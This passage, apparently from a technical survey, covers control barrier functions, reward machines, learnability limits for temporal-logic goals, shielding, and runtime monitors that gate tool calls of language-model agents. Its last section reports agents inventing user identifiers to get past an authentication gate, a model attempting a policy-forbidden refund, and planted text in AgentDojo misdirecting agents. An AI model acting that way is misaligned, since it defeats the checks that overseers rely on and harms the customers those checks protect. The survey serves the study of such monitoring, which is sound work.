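The barrier in the corridor example works because its designer knew the robot's top speed. An allowance that stayed at 4.5 m for 4 s and then fell to zero in the last second would set the same deadline but require a speed of 4.5 m/s. Lindemann and Dimarogonas's proof doesn't rule out such an allowance, because it assumes that commands have no upper limit and that the robot can move in any direction.

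Tumova and colleagues describe finding valid barriers for robots with limited commands as a difficult open problem. Researchers have made progress on parts of it:

- Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, build the limits into barriers for a broad part of STL, including some nested formulas.
- Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, split a barrier into a fixed part and a part that changes with time. They work out when the changing part preserves the guarantee, so the designer can alter it without redesigning the fixed part.
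- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, use a backup control strategy, projected a short time ahead, to construct the allowed sets while the robot runs.

Some robots' commands don't directly affect the barrier's rate of change. A car's pedals set its acceleration, but the rate at which x − 0.9t changes depends on the car's current speed, so the condition places no limit on the pedals at that instant. Liu and colleagues use high-order barriers, which deal with this by applying a similar condition to the rate of change.

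The guarantee also depends on the model of how commands produce motion. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip and it moves 5% slower than commanded. With a fixed command of 0.9 m/s, it would stop 22.5 cm short. If the controller measures the position continuously and keeps using α(b) = b when b is negative, it commands a higher speed as the robot falls behind, and the robot ends about 5 cm short. The feedback corrects most of the error, but the robot still violates the formula unless the designer adds a margin.

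### States from which the task is still possible

A barrier's allowed set may exclude states from which the robot could still succeed. Reachability analysis computes all the states from which success is possible. At 1 m/s, the corridor robot can still pass 4.5 m by 5 s if its position at time t is at least t − 0.5 metres.

| Time (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest position the barrier allows (m) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
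| Lowest position from which success is possible (m) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If the robot's state is outside the second set, no controller can satisfy the formula, so the set is a useful check before a mission starts. Computing the set usually involves solving an equation over a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, train a neural network to approximate these sets. Their test robot moves in a plane with limited acceleration. It must stay in one of two regions for 5 s, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The trained network computed the set in 0.038 s, compared with 39.5 s for the grid method. But the training data came from the grid method, so the slow computation has to run first.

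When a formula joins two goals with "and", a robot can be in the reachable set of each goal and still be unable to meet both. In the middle of a corridor, for example, it may have time to reach either end but not both. Choi and colleagues compute a set for each order of visits and take the union, which means 120 orders for five places.

In simulations from 100 random starting states, the robot completed the mission from every state inside the computed set, and the planner found no valid trajectory from any state outside it. That is good evidence for this task, but 100 samples can't rule out an error rate of 2%, and the network's training encourages conservative estimates without guaranteeing them. The tests also assumed no disturbances. Choi and colleagues use the set to check feasibility, and use a mixed-integer planner and a tracking controller to move the robot. They propose turning the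 set into a barrier as future work.

### Nested formulas and "or"

Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, use reachable sets to extend barriers to nested formulas. They arrange the formula as a tree and work up from the basic conditions. If the corridor robot must get within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark in the first 5 s and then stay for 2 s, the formula is F_[0,5] G_[0,2] near, where "near" holds between 4.5 m and 5.5 m. A robot that can stop instantly can stay near the mark from any of these positions. It can reach them within 5 s from anywhere up to 10.5 m, including its start at 0 m.

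Each temporal operator then gets its own barrier. One brings the robot into the band by 5 s, and the other keeps it there for 2 s. If the robot arrives at 4 s, the controller shifts the second barrier to run from 4 s to 6 s.

If the initial state lies in the set for the whole formula and the optimization program has a solution at every instant, the trajectory satisfies the formula. The method doesn't guarantee that the barriers are compatible. The sets are also hard to compute for robots with nonlinear dynamics, although approximating them with smaller sets still gives a sound controller.

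The construction can be much stricter than the formula because it replaces "until" with "always" and "eventually" over the full interval. Under ¬server_room U_[0,60] badge, a robot would have to stay out of the server room for all 60 minutes, even if it collected the badge in the first minute. The problem is worse for patrols. In the tree as Yu and colleagues define it, G_[0,60] F_[0,20] kitchen becomes a requirement to reach the kitchen within 20 minutes and stay there for 60. This satisfies the formula, but if the robot must also keep returning to the lab, the two stays overlap and the program has no solution.

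"Or" is a problem for barriers because it joins separate allowed sets. Suppose a robot must reach one of two chargers. If the allowed set shrinks into two separate pieces and one then disappears, a robot in that piece has no continuous path to the other. The natural barrier for "or" is the larger of the two barriers. It has a sharp corner wherever they are equal, so the usual condition on its slope doesn't apply there. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, handle the corners with extra constraints that use the smooth pieces on either side.

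Yu and colleagues instead choose one option before the robot starts. This loses nothing for "eventually A or B", but it turns "always A or B" into the stricter "always A, or always B". A robot avoiding a rectangular obstacle would then have to stay on the same side of it for the whole interval. A planner can choose better, and *STL-GCS* (2026) pairs one with a controller that switches between barriers.

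In *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) aim to cover all of STL with a single tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time. An optimiser shapes the tube so that trajectories inside it have positive robustness, and the barrier then keeps the robot in the tube. The optimiser checks a finite sample of points, and a bound on how fast the robustness can change extends the result to the points in between. Das and colleagues demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, and report faster computation than mixed-integer and earlier barrier methods.

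The optimiser's constraints cover only trajectories that stay at a fixed position relative to the tube's centre. This is enough for "always" requirements, but a robot that moves around inside the tube could miss a target smaller than the tube. To rule that out, the whole tube must fit inside the target at some point within the time allowed. The optimisation also leaves out the robot's dynamics, so it can produce a tube that moves faster than the robot can follow.

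## Using a formula to train a learning agent

Every planning and control method so far starts from a model of how the robot moves. Reinforcement learning is used when no such model is available. An agent tries actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward after each step. From many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent can sample next states but doesn't know their probabilities. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

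### Why "A, then B" needs a memory

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it can't depend on whether a robot arriving at B has already been to A. On the four-place map from the section on automata, if the move from the hall to B earns a positive reward, the delivery robot can collect it without ever going to A. If the move earns nothing, the robot has no reason to go to B.

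The remedy is the same as in planning: the agent observes a pair, its place and the automaton's state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, built this idea into a device that produces the reward as well. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of the agent's latest move, changes state and outputs a reward. For the delivery robot it has two working states and two final ones:

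| Machine state | Reads w | Reads a | Reads b | Reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A (start) | Wet, reward 0 | After A, reward 0 | Before A, reward 0 | Before A, reward 0 |
| After A | Wet, reward 0 | After A, reward 0 | **Delivered, reward 1** | After A, reward 0 |

An attempt ends when the machine reaches Wet or Delivered, so the machine checks for water only until delivery, which is enough for a robot that parks at B.

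Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can now find the policy. It keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every pair. After each move it shifts the estimate part of the way towards r + γ × (the best estimate in the new pair). With γ = 0.9, the estimates for the hall settle at these values:

| Action in the hall | Before A | After A |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Go to B | 0.66 | 1 |
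| Stay | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The best action is to go to A in the first column and to B in the second.

Because the designer wrote the machine, the learner can use the machine's rules as well as its output. When the robot drives from the hall to B before it has been to A, it earns nothing. But the program can look up the reward the machine would have given in the state After A, which is 1, and use it to update the second column, so one move updates both columns. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this learning from counterfactual experiences, and found that methods that use the machine's structure learn good policies from fewer samples.

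A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count indefinitely, for instance how often the robot has visited a place. The basic version gives a fixed reward for each transition, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends it to rewards that vary at random. The machine's state can also make up for things the agent can't see. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that a perfect machine, which records everything relevant from the past, makes a partly hidden environment behave like an ordinary Markov decision process.

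### The highest return and the best chance of success

An agent trained on a formula should learn the policy most likely to satisfy it, but discounting can give a higher return to a faster policy that fails more often. For example, a robot that gets a reward of 1 for making a delivery might have a shortcut that takes 3 moves but leaves it permanently stuck one time in ten, and a detour that takes 10 moves and always works. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the shortcut's expected return is 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73 and the detour's is 0.9⁹ = 0.39, so training favours the shortcut. With γ = 0.99, the detour has the higher return, 0.91 to 0.88. If the detour took 1,000 moves, γ would have to be at least about 0.9999 for training to favour it.

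Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem has no general solution, even for the simple formula F b. For any reward machine and discount factor chosen in advance, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to reach b. Their proof uses a similar pair of routes, a quick one that occasionally fails and a certain one that takes very long. Discounted return depends mostly on the first few steps, so if the certain route is slow enough, it earns less than the quick one. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

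Averaging the reward per step over an endless run removes the need for a discount. If a machine outputs 0 until the robot reaches B and 1 at every step afterwards, the average is 1 for every run that reaches B, however late, and 0 for every other run, so the expected average is exactly the probability of success. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually reach" and "always avoid" formulas, but not for the patrol G F kitchen. Suppose a machine outputs 1 for each visit to the kitchen. A route that passes the kitchen every second step, but has a one in ten chance that the robot breaks down for good before it arrives, has an expected average of 0.45. A route that passes the kitchen once in 1,000 steps without fail averages only 0.001, although it is the only one of the two that is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that for every machine that reads only labels,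 there is an environment where the route with the highest average is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula. They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states could avoid this problem.

### Robustness as the reward

The robustness score is the obvious reward for signal temporal logic (STL), and many researchers have used it. It can guide a learner even when every run fails, because a run that nearly satisfies the formula scores higher than one that falls far short.

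However, the policy with the highest expected robustness can also be the wrong one. The corridor robot had to get within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark in 5 seconds. A policy that always stops at 4.6 m scores 0.1 and never fails. Another stops at exactly 5 m in 60% of runs, scoring 0.5, and at 4.4 m in the other 40%, scoring −0.1. Its average is 0.26, so maximizing expected robustness would select it even though it fails in 40% of runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) reject expected robustness as a training target for this reason in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

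If the formula has a finite horizon, an exact alternative is to give an undiscounted reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula, but a run that nearly satisfies it gets the same reward as any other failure.

Robustness also depends on the whole run, so it has the same memory problem as "A, then B". One can add recent history to the agent's observation, but a formula with a long horizon requires a long history.

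### Rewarding accepting states

A run satisfies an LTL formula when it passes through an accepting state of the formula's Büchi automaton infinitely often, so another approach rewards the agent for each visit to such a state. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces this line of work to Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who derived rewards from Rabin automata in 2014. In 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues found cases in which that scheme rewards the wrong behaviour. They and another group switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These may require a guess, as for the settle pattern F G p, which the agent makes by taking an extra action that means "from now on, p stays true".

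A fixed reward per visit with a single discount factor still favours frequent visits over guaranteed ones. Bozkurt and colleagues adopt a later scheme with two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state earns a small reward r, and the discount factor there is 1 − r. Other states earn nothing and have a discount factor of 1 − r², which is much closer to 1. Without discounting between visits, an endless series of visits would earn r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to 1. A run with only n visits earns at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as r does. So for small r, the return is close to 1 for runs that satisfy the formula and close to 0 for the others, and its average is close to the probability of satisfying the formula.

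How small r must be depends on the environment. The table gives the expected returns of the two kitchen routes, counted from the first visit. The routes' true probabilities of success are 0.9 and 1.

| r | Kitchen every 2nd step, 10% breakdowns | Kitchen every 1,000th step, no breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Only the smallest r ranks the routes correctly, and a longer route would need an even smaller one. Alur and colleagues restate the known guarantee that for every environment and formula, some setting is good enough, but it depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. In practice, people pick a value close to the limit and hope it is close enough. A very small r also makes learning harder, because the rewards become tiny and the learner has to look many thousands of steps ahead.

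### Reward machines with clocks

To follow an STL formula with deadlines, an agent needs more memory than a list of states, because it has to know how much time is left. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. When a deadline starts to run, their reward machine adds an entry with a new clock to a list, and the agent observes the whole list. The reward is r times the share of the machine's weight that is in accepting states.

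They also blur the edges of each condition, so that runs that satisfy it by a wider margin earn more reward. In their example, the agent must stay within 1 unit of position 4 and return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves, and r is 0.1. At position 3.1, which is 0.1 inside the edge, the machine treats the agent as inside with probability 0.6. It splits the other 0.4 equally between carrying on and starting a new clock that waits for a return. As a result, 0.8 of the weight is in an accepting state, and the reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08.

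Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return is 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. By their argument, a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, so no policy can achieve it on a task where the agent must first reach a goal. For returns below 1, they claim only that the return is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

They tested the method in five simulated environments, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling robot arms and a robotic hand. Each formula constrained one horizontal position, rescaled so that the same numbers applied in every environment. The easier task was to go above 3, then below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. The harder task also required the agent to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either target region. The baselines used robustness as the reward. For memory, they used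 either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. All methods used the same learning algorithm, with 400,000 training steps and five random seeds.

On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate. It beat the baselines everywhere except in Fetch, a robot-arm environment where they were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines got much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible rate. A version without the blurred edges satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually with less margin. The researchers report the comparisons as learning curves rather than final figures, and they smoothed the curves with a filter that keeps the highest recent value, which makes unstable methods look better than they are.

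The result is good evidence for the package as a whole on tasks with deadlines. The baselines lacked both the list of clocks and the different reward, so we can't tell which one produced the improvement. The experiments also set both discount factors to 0.99, a common default, so the theory behind the two-discount scheme doesn't cover the trained agents. The list holds at most 50 entries, and the machine discards any further ones, which counts as a failure. A formula that starts many deadlines at once could therefore exceed its memory.

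### What no learner can guarantee

Researchers often want a learning algorithm to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Given a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only moderately with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. Better rewards therefore can't provide this guarantee for other formulas.

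The reason is easiest to see with two levers. A robot must eventually get through a door, F through. Each lever usually does nothing. With a small probability p per pull, one lever opens the door and the other locks it forever, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Always pulling the right one succeeds with certainty, however small p is. Until something happens, though, the robot has learned nothing about which is right, and its choice is a coin toss. The probability that nothing happens in N pulls is (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the robot needs at least

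N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 pulls when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of pulls fixed in advance is enough.

Adding a deadline changes this, because rare events matter only when the formula gives them unlimited time to happen. If the robot has to get through the door within 20 steps and p is one in a million, even the right lever works only about once in 50,000 attempts. Both levers are within a tiny ε of the best, so the robot doesn't need to learn which one is right.

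The same holds for G ¬w. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the water at each step, it stays dry for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, but the probability that it stays dry forever is zero. A modest number of samples cannot distinguish this robot from one that never slips. Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety formulas. They also showed that no step-by-step conversion of safety formulas into discounted rewards guarantees that a policy with a nearly optimal return has a nearly optimal chance of success, so a cleverer reward scheme of this kind could not correct the weakness.

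Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on a version of the two-lever problem, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a good policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. Someone using these algorithms on a real problem wouldn't know p, so they couldn't tell how likely they were to have learned a good policy from the samples they had taken.

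This is a result about the worst environment, and an agent may still learn well in a particular one. What nobody can give is a guarantee that holds for all environments. Yang and colleagues list several ways to get a weaker or narrower one:

- Use a formula with a deadline. "Stay dry for the next 1,000 steps" is finitary.
- Know something about the environment, such as a lower limit on the transition probabilities. If p is never below 0.01, the formula above asks for 161 pulls.
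- Accept an algorithm that reports how good its policy is, even if the report is sometimes that it can't say.
- Change the meaning of the operators. Geometric LTL, for example, gives each operator a random time limit.

The accepting-state rewards belong to the last group, because at any fixed setting they train the agent on a substitute for the formula.

### Shielding

During training, an agent that learns by trial and error may also drive into the water before it learns to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method that prevents such violations for safety formulas. A program uses the formula and an abstract model of the environment to compute a shield, a filter between the agent and the environment that blocks every action that could lead to a violation.

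A shield must check more than one step ahead. Suppose a corridor is divided into cells, with water from cell 5 onwards. The robot moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 between steps. If it is at cell 2 with speed 1 and accelerates, it moves to cell 4, which is dry. But its speed is now 2, so it must move at least one cell on the next step, which takes it into the water. The shield must therefore forbid that acceleration.

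The program finds such traps by solving a game like those in the section on automata. It starts with all dry combinations of position and speed, and deletes any from which every action might lead to the water or to a deleted combination. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. In this example, it deletes only cell 4 with speed 2. The shield then permits only actions that are sure to lead to a remaining combination.

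The shield works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the formula, the model and the observed behaviour. In the original experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better, plausibly because they wasted no attempts on runs that were bound to fail. The shield has to stay on after training, since an agent that never experienced a violation may not have learned to avoid one. The barrier filters of the last section work similarly for continuous commands, and the next section describes filters for agents built on language models.

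Shielding avoids the limit on learning because its guarantee comes from the model instead of from samples. The model doesn't need probabilities or rewards, but it must include every transition that can happen, however rare. It must also label the states correctly, so that "wet" in the model means wet in the corridor. If the brakes sometimes fail and the model leaves this out, the shield lets the robot drive towards the water at speed 1, and a failure at cell 4 sends it into the water. If the model instead allows for brake failure at every step, no speed above zero is safe, so the shield permits only standing still. The robot then satisfies G ¬w but never makes a delivery.

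## Monitoring and blocking the actions of language-model agents

A shield needs a model of the environment to work out which actions might lead to a violation later. Nobody has such a model for an agent built on a large language model (LLM). Such an agent acts by writing tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as "look up this order" or "send this email". The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the LLM reads before writing its next call. Because no equations predict what the LLM will write, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) treats the agent as a black box that takes in the history so far and returns an output.

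A formula can still apply to the agent's actions. Each tool call becomes a step in a trace, and a labelling function turns the call and its result into propositions. A monitor can then check the trace against the formula while the agent runs. A monitor that checks each call before the software runs it can also act as a gate and block the call.

### Three verdicts

A monitor has seen only part of a run, but an LTL formula describes the whole of it. Alamdari and colleagues use a version of LTL with three verdicts, which depend on how the run could continue:

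- **Satisfied:** the formula is true whatever happens next.
- **Violated:** the formula is false whatever happens next.
- **Undecided:** some continuations make it true and others make it false.

A monitor can compute the verdict by progression, which means that after each step it replaces the formula with what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, F paid requires that payment eventually happens. If payment happens at this step, the formula becomes "true"; otherwise it carries over to the next step. G ¬w, which requires that the floor is never wet, carries over as long as the floor is dry and becomes "false" at the first wet step. A formula that has become "true" or "false" stays that way. People can read the remaining formulas, so the monitor can show which rule the agent broke. An operator can also add a rule without rebuilding an automaton.

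Progression can miss a conflict between rules. The formula F p ∧ G ¬p can never be true, but as long as p is false, both halves carry over unchanged and the verdict stays "undecided". Finding the conflict early requires a solver.

### Authenticating before reading a record

A customer-service agent has to verify who a customer is before it reads that customer's record. Let auth mean that a verification call has succeeded at this step, and let read mean that the agent calls the function that returns the record. The rule is

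¬read W auth

where W is the weak until from the section on translating goals. Under progression, the formula becomes "true" at a step with auth, "false" at a step with read but no auth, and carries over otherwise.

| Step | Good run | Verdict | Bad run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up opening hours | undecided | looks up opening hours | undecided |
| 2 | verifies the customer | satisfied | reads the record | violated |
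| 3 | reads the record | satisfied | verifies the customer | violated |

In the bad run, the agent verifies the customer at step 3, which is too late to change the verdict. A gate would add the proposed call to the trace before running it, get the verdict "violated", and block the call. The agent could then verify the customer and try again, which would make the run a good one.

Ordinary until, ¬read U auth, would give the same table. But U also requires auth to happen at some point, as in the badge example, so the agent would have to check people's identity even if they only asked when the shop opens.

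One can also write the rule as G(read → P auth), where P is Prior's past operator, here including the present. Many monitoring tools use this form because checking it requires only the history.

An agent that verifies Ann and then reads Bob's record still satisfies the formula, because the propositions don't record whose identity or whose record is involved. The rule has to hold separately for every customer c, as ¬read(c) W auth(c). A logic with such variables is called first-order temporal logic. The trace must also record one call per step. If the agent sends the identity check and the read at once and they share a step, the trace satisfies the formula even though the check may not have finished when the read began.

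### What blocking can enforce

Blocking works when making a call is what breaks the rule. If the gate removes the call, the rule remains unbroken.

Blocking calls that violate a rule doesn't work when the rule only requires something to happen "eventually". Alamdari and colleagues give the rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives, or G(invoice → F paid). Paying after one day and paying after six months both satisfy this rule, so no call ever violates it. A monitor checking it would return "undecided" on every log, however long.

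Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, so the monitor can report a missed payment. But a gate still can't enforce the deadline, because the agent breaks it by doing nothing. The gate can only block other calls, or keep the agent from finishing, until the agent has paid.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that makes the system check the rule, a predicate, which is the condition it checks, and an enforcement, which is what it does if the condition holds. For the customer record, the trigger is a call to the read function, the predicate is that no verification has succeeded in this session, and the enforcement is to block the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that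 write code, stopped all hazardous actions by embodied agents and reached full compliance in autonomous driving. These results measure violations and don't show how many tasks the agents finished. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. Its rules can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls and to stored data. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only if an earlier call found the user's account and the order belongs to that account. This prevents an agent that has found Ann's account from looking up Bob's order.

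When the model finishes writing a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. It then uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. If Z3 finds none or runs out of time, Agent-C deletes the text back to the function's name and has the model write a different call. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead. Providers of commercial models don't expose the probabilities this method needs, so with those models Agent-C discards the call and prompts the model again.

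Agent-C also accepts "after" rules, such as requiring an agent that opens a file to close it later. The solver lets the agent open the file because it could still close it. If another rule forbade closing that file, the solver would stop the agent from opening it. Progression misses this kind of conflict. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run with an error. Its guarantee covers runs that end normally.

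Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. In the table, "kept the policy" and "finished" refer to the ordinary tasks, and a task counts as finished only if the agent also kept the policy. "Harm" is the share of adversarial tasks in which the customer got the forbidden result. DynaGuard is a guardrail that uses a second language model as the judge.

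| Agent | Retail: kept the policy (%) | Retail: finished (%) | Retail: harm (%) | Airline: kept the policy (%) | Airline: finished (%) | Airline: harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 0 |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 79.3 | 38.7 | 0 |
| with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 | 100 | 35.8 | 0 |
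| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 11.8 |
| with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 | 100 | 43.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 | 100 | 42.8 | 0 |

Agent-C is designed to reach 100% in the policy columns, so those results mainly show that the software works. The harm columns are more interesting, although 29.4% is only five of 17 tasks. In one of these tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it even though its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

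In both tests, Qwen3-32B finished about twice as many tasks with Agent-C as without a guardrail, but the commercial models gained only a few percentage points. Sonnet's gain in the airline test was less than one task out of 50, and AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C there with Qwen3-32B. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and didn't test AgentSpec on the commercial models. Dantas and colleagues quote lower policy figures for the commercial models without Agent-C, 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, which match an average over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones.

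Kamath and colleagues give running times for Agent-C, although Dantas and colleagues also list its overhead as unquantified. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail. Rewriting only the faulty part of a call helps limit this overhead. When Kamath and colleagues made Agent-C prompt Qwen3-8B again from the start each time, the model wrote 67% more text per retail task and finished 36.5% of the tasks instead of 42.1%.

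A team can also use such rules outside the gate, to score recorded runs and as a reward for fine-tuning the model. Giving credit for each rule the agent follows provides more information for training than a single pass or fail. But an agent that never calls a tool satisfies every "before" rule, so the reward must also count finished tasks.

### When blocking calls doesn't get the task done

Dantas and colleagues consider a τ-bench result the most consequential in their review. In a study of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, a gate blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The main cause was that blocked agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and kept inventing more when the gate blocked those too. The review calls this the verifier tax.

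"Safely and correctly" is the same standard as "finished" in the table above, where Agent-C's results look much better. One likely reason is that Agent-C makes the model write another call instead of just refusing. It also checks identifiers against the stored data. Part of the low figure may also be due to weak agents rather than the gate, since Qwen3-8B on its own finished only 11% to 12% of the tasks. The DynaGuard row, however, supports the review's concern. Adding that guardrail to Qwen3-32B more than doubled the share of retail runs that followed the policy but cut finished tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%.

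Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven claims as very low in certainty, including the verifier tax and the claim that enforcement reaches 100% compliance. They suggest that agents handle refusals badly because refusals are rare in their training data, but say that no study in the review has tested this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found no significant effect.

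Another approach is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. *Soteria* (2026) does this but also keeps a gate that can block actions during the run, because some rules may remain unverified and the agent may depart from its plan. If the gate blocks an action, the agent has to recover by itself, with a warning about the violation added to its instructions. For high-stakes work, a stricter mode permits only planned steps whose conditions hold.

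### Where the propositions come from

It is easy to tell whether an agent called the refund function before the identity check, because the software that runs the calls records both. Someone still has to connect function names to propositions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sorted tools into types such as "payment" and "deletion" by looking for keywords in their names. This matched a careful manual sorting for 47 of 54 tools. In one early mistake, the letters "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack.

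They then wrote five general rules that require approval before the agent deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or operates a device. They applied the rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and documents is meant to misdirect the agent. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and in 29.3% of the 123 ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work consists largely of payments, the rules fired in 79.2% of ordinary runs.

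In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rule "no payment without approval" forbids all payments. This is a result of the benchmark's setup, not a fault in the logic. By contrast, in 52.5% of recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. A rule like this needs both a proposition for approval and a setting in which the user can give it.

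More informative propositions reduced false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records. In the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 ordinary runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The records have to be trustworthy, because outsiders can write some of the text that a monitor reads.

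Some requirements depend on what a message means. In R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled records, most unsafe cases involve content such as misinformation or leaked private information. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than chance.

A rule such as G ¬deceptive needs a classifier to decide whether each message is deceptive, and the classifier's errors pass into the verdict. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, with independent errors. An honest run of 100 messages then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one false alarm, and a single false alarm makes the verdict "violated" permanently. Errors that hide violations can be worse. If a labeller wrongly reports auth once, ¬read W auth becomes "true" and the gate never checks that rule again.

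Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct if the labeller makes no mistakes. For noisy labels, they offer a version that resets after a violation, so it can count how often an agent breaks a rule instead of stopping at the first apparent violation.

### Auditing logs and predicting violations

Many developers have a language model read the whole log and judge whether the agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which a language model only labels each step and an LTL monitor computes the verdict. They tested both on logs from three simulated environments: package delivery by truck, a cooking game and science experiments.

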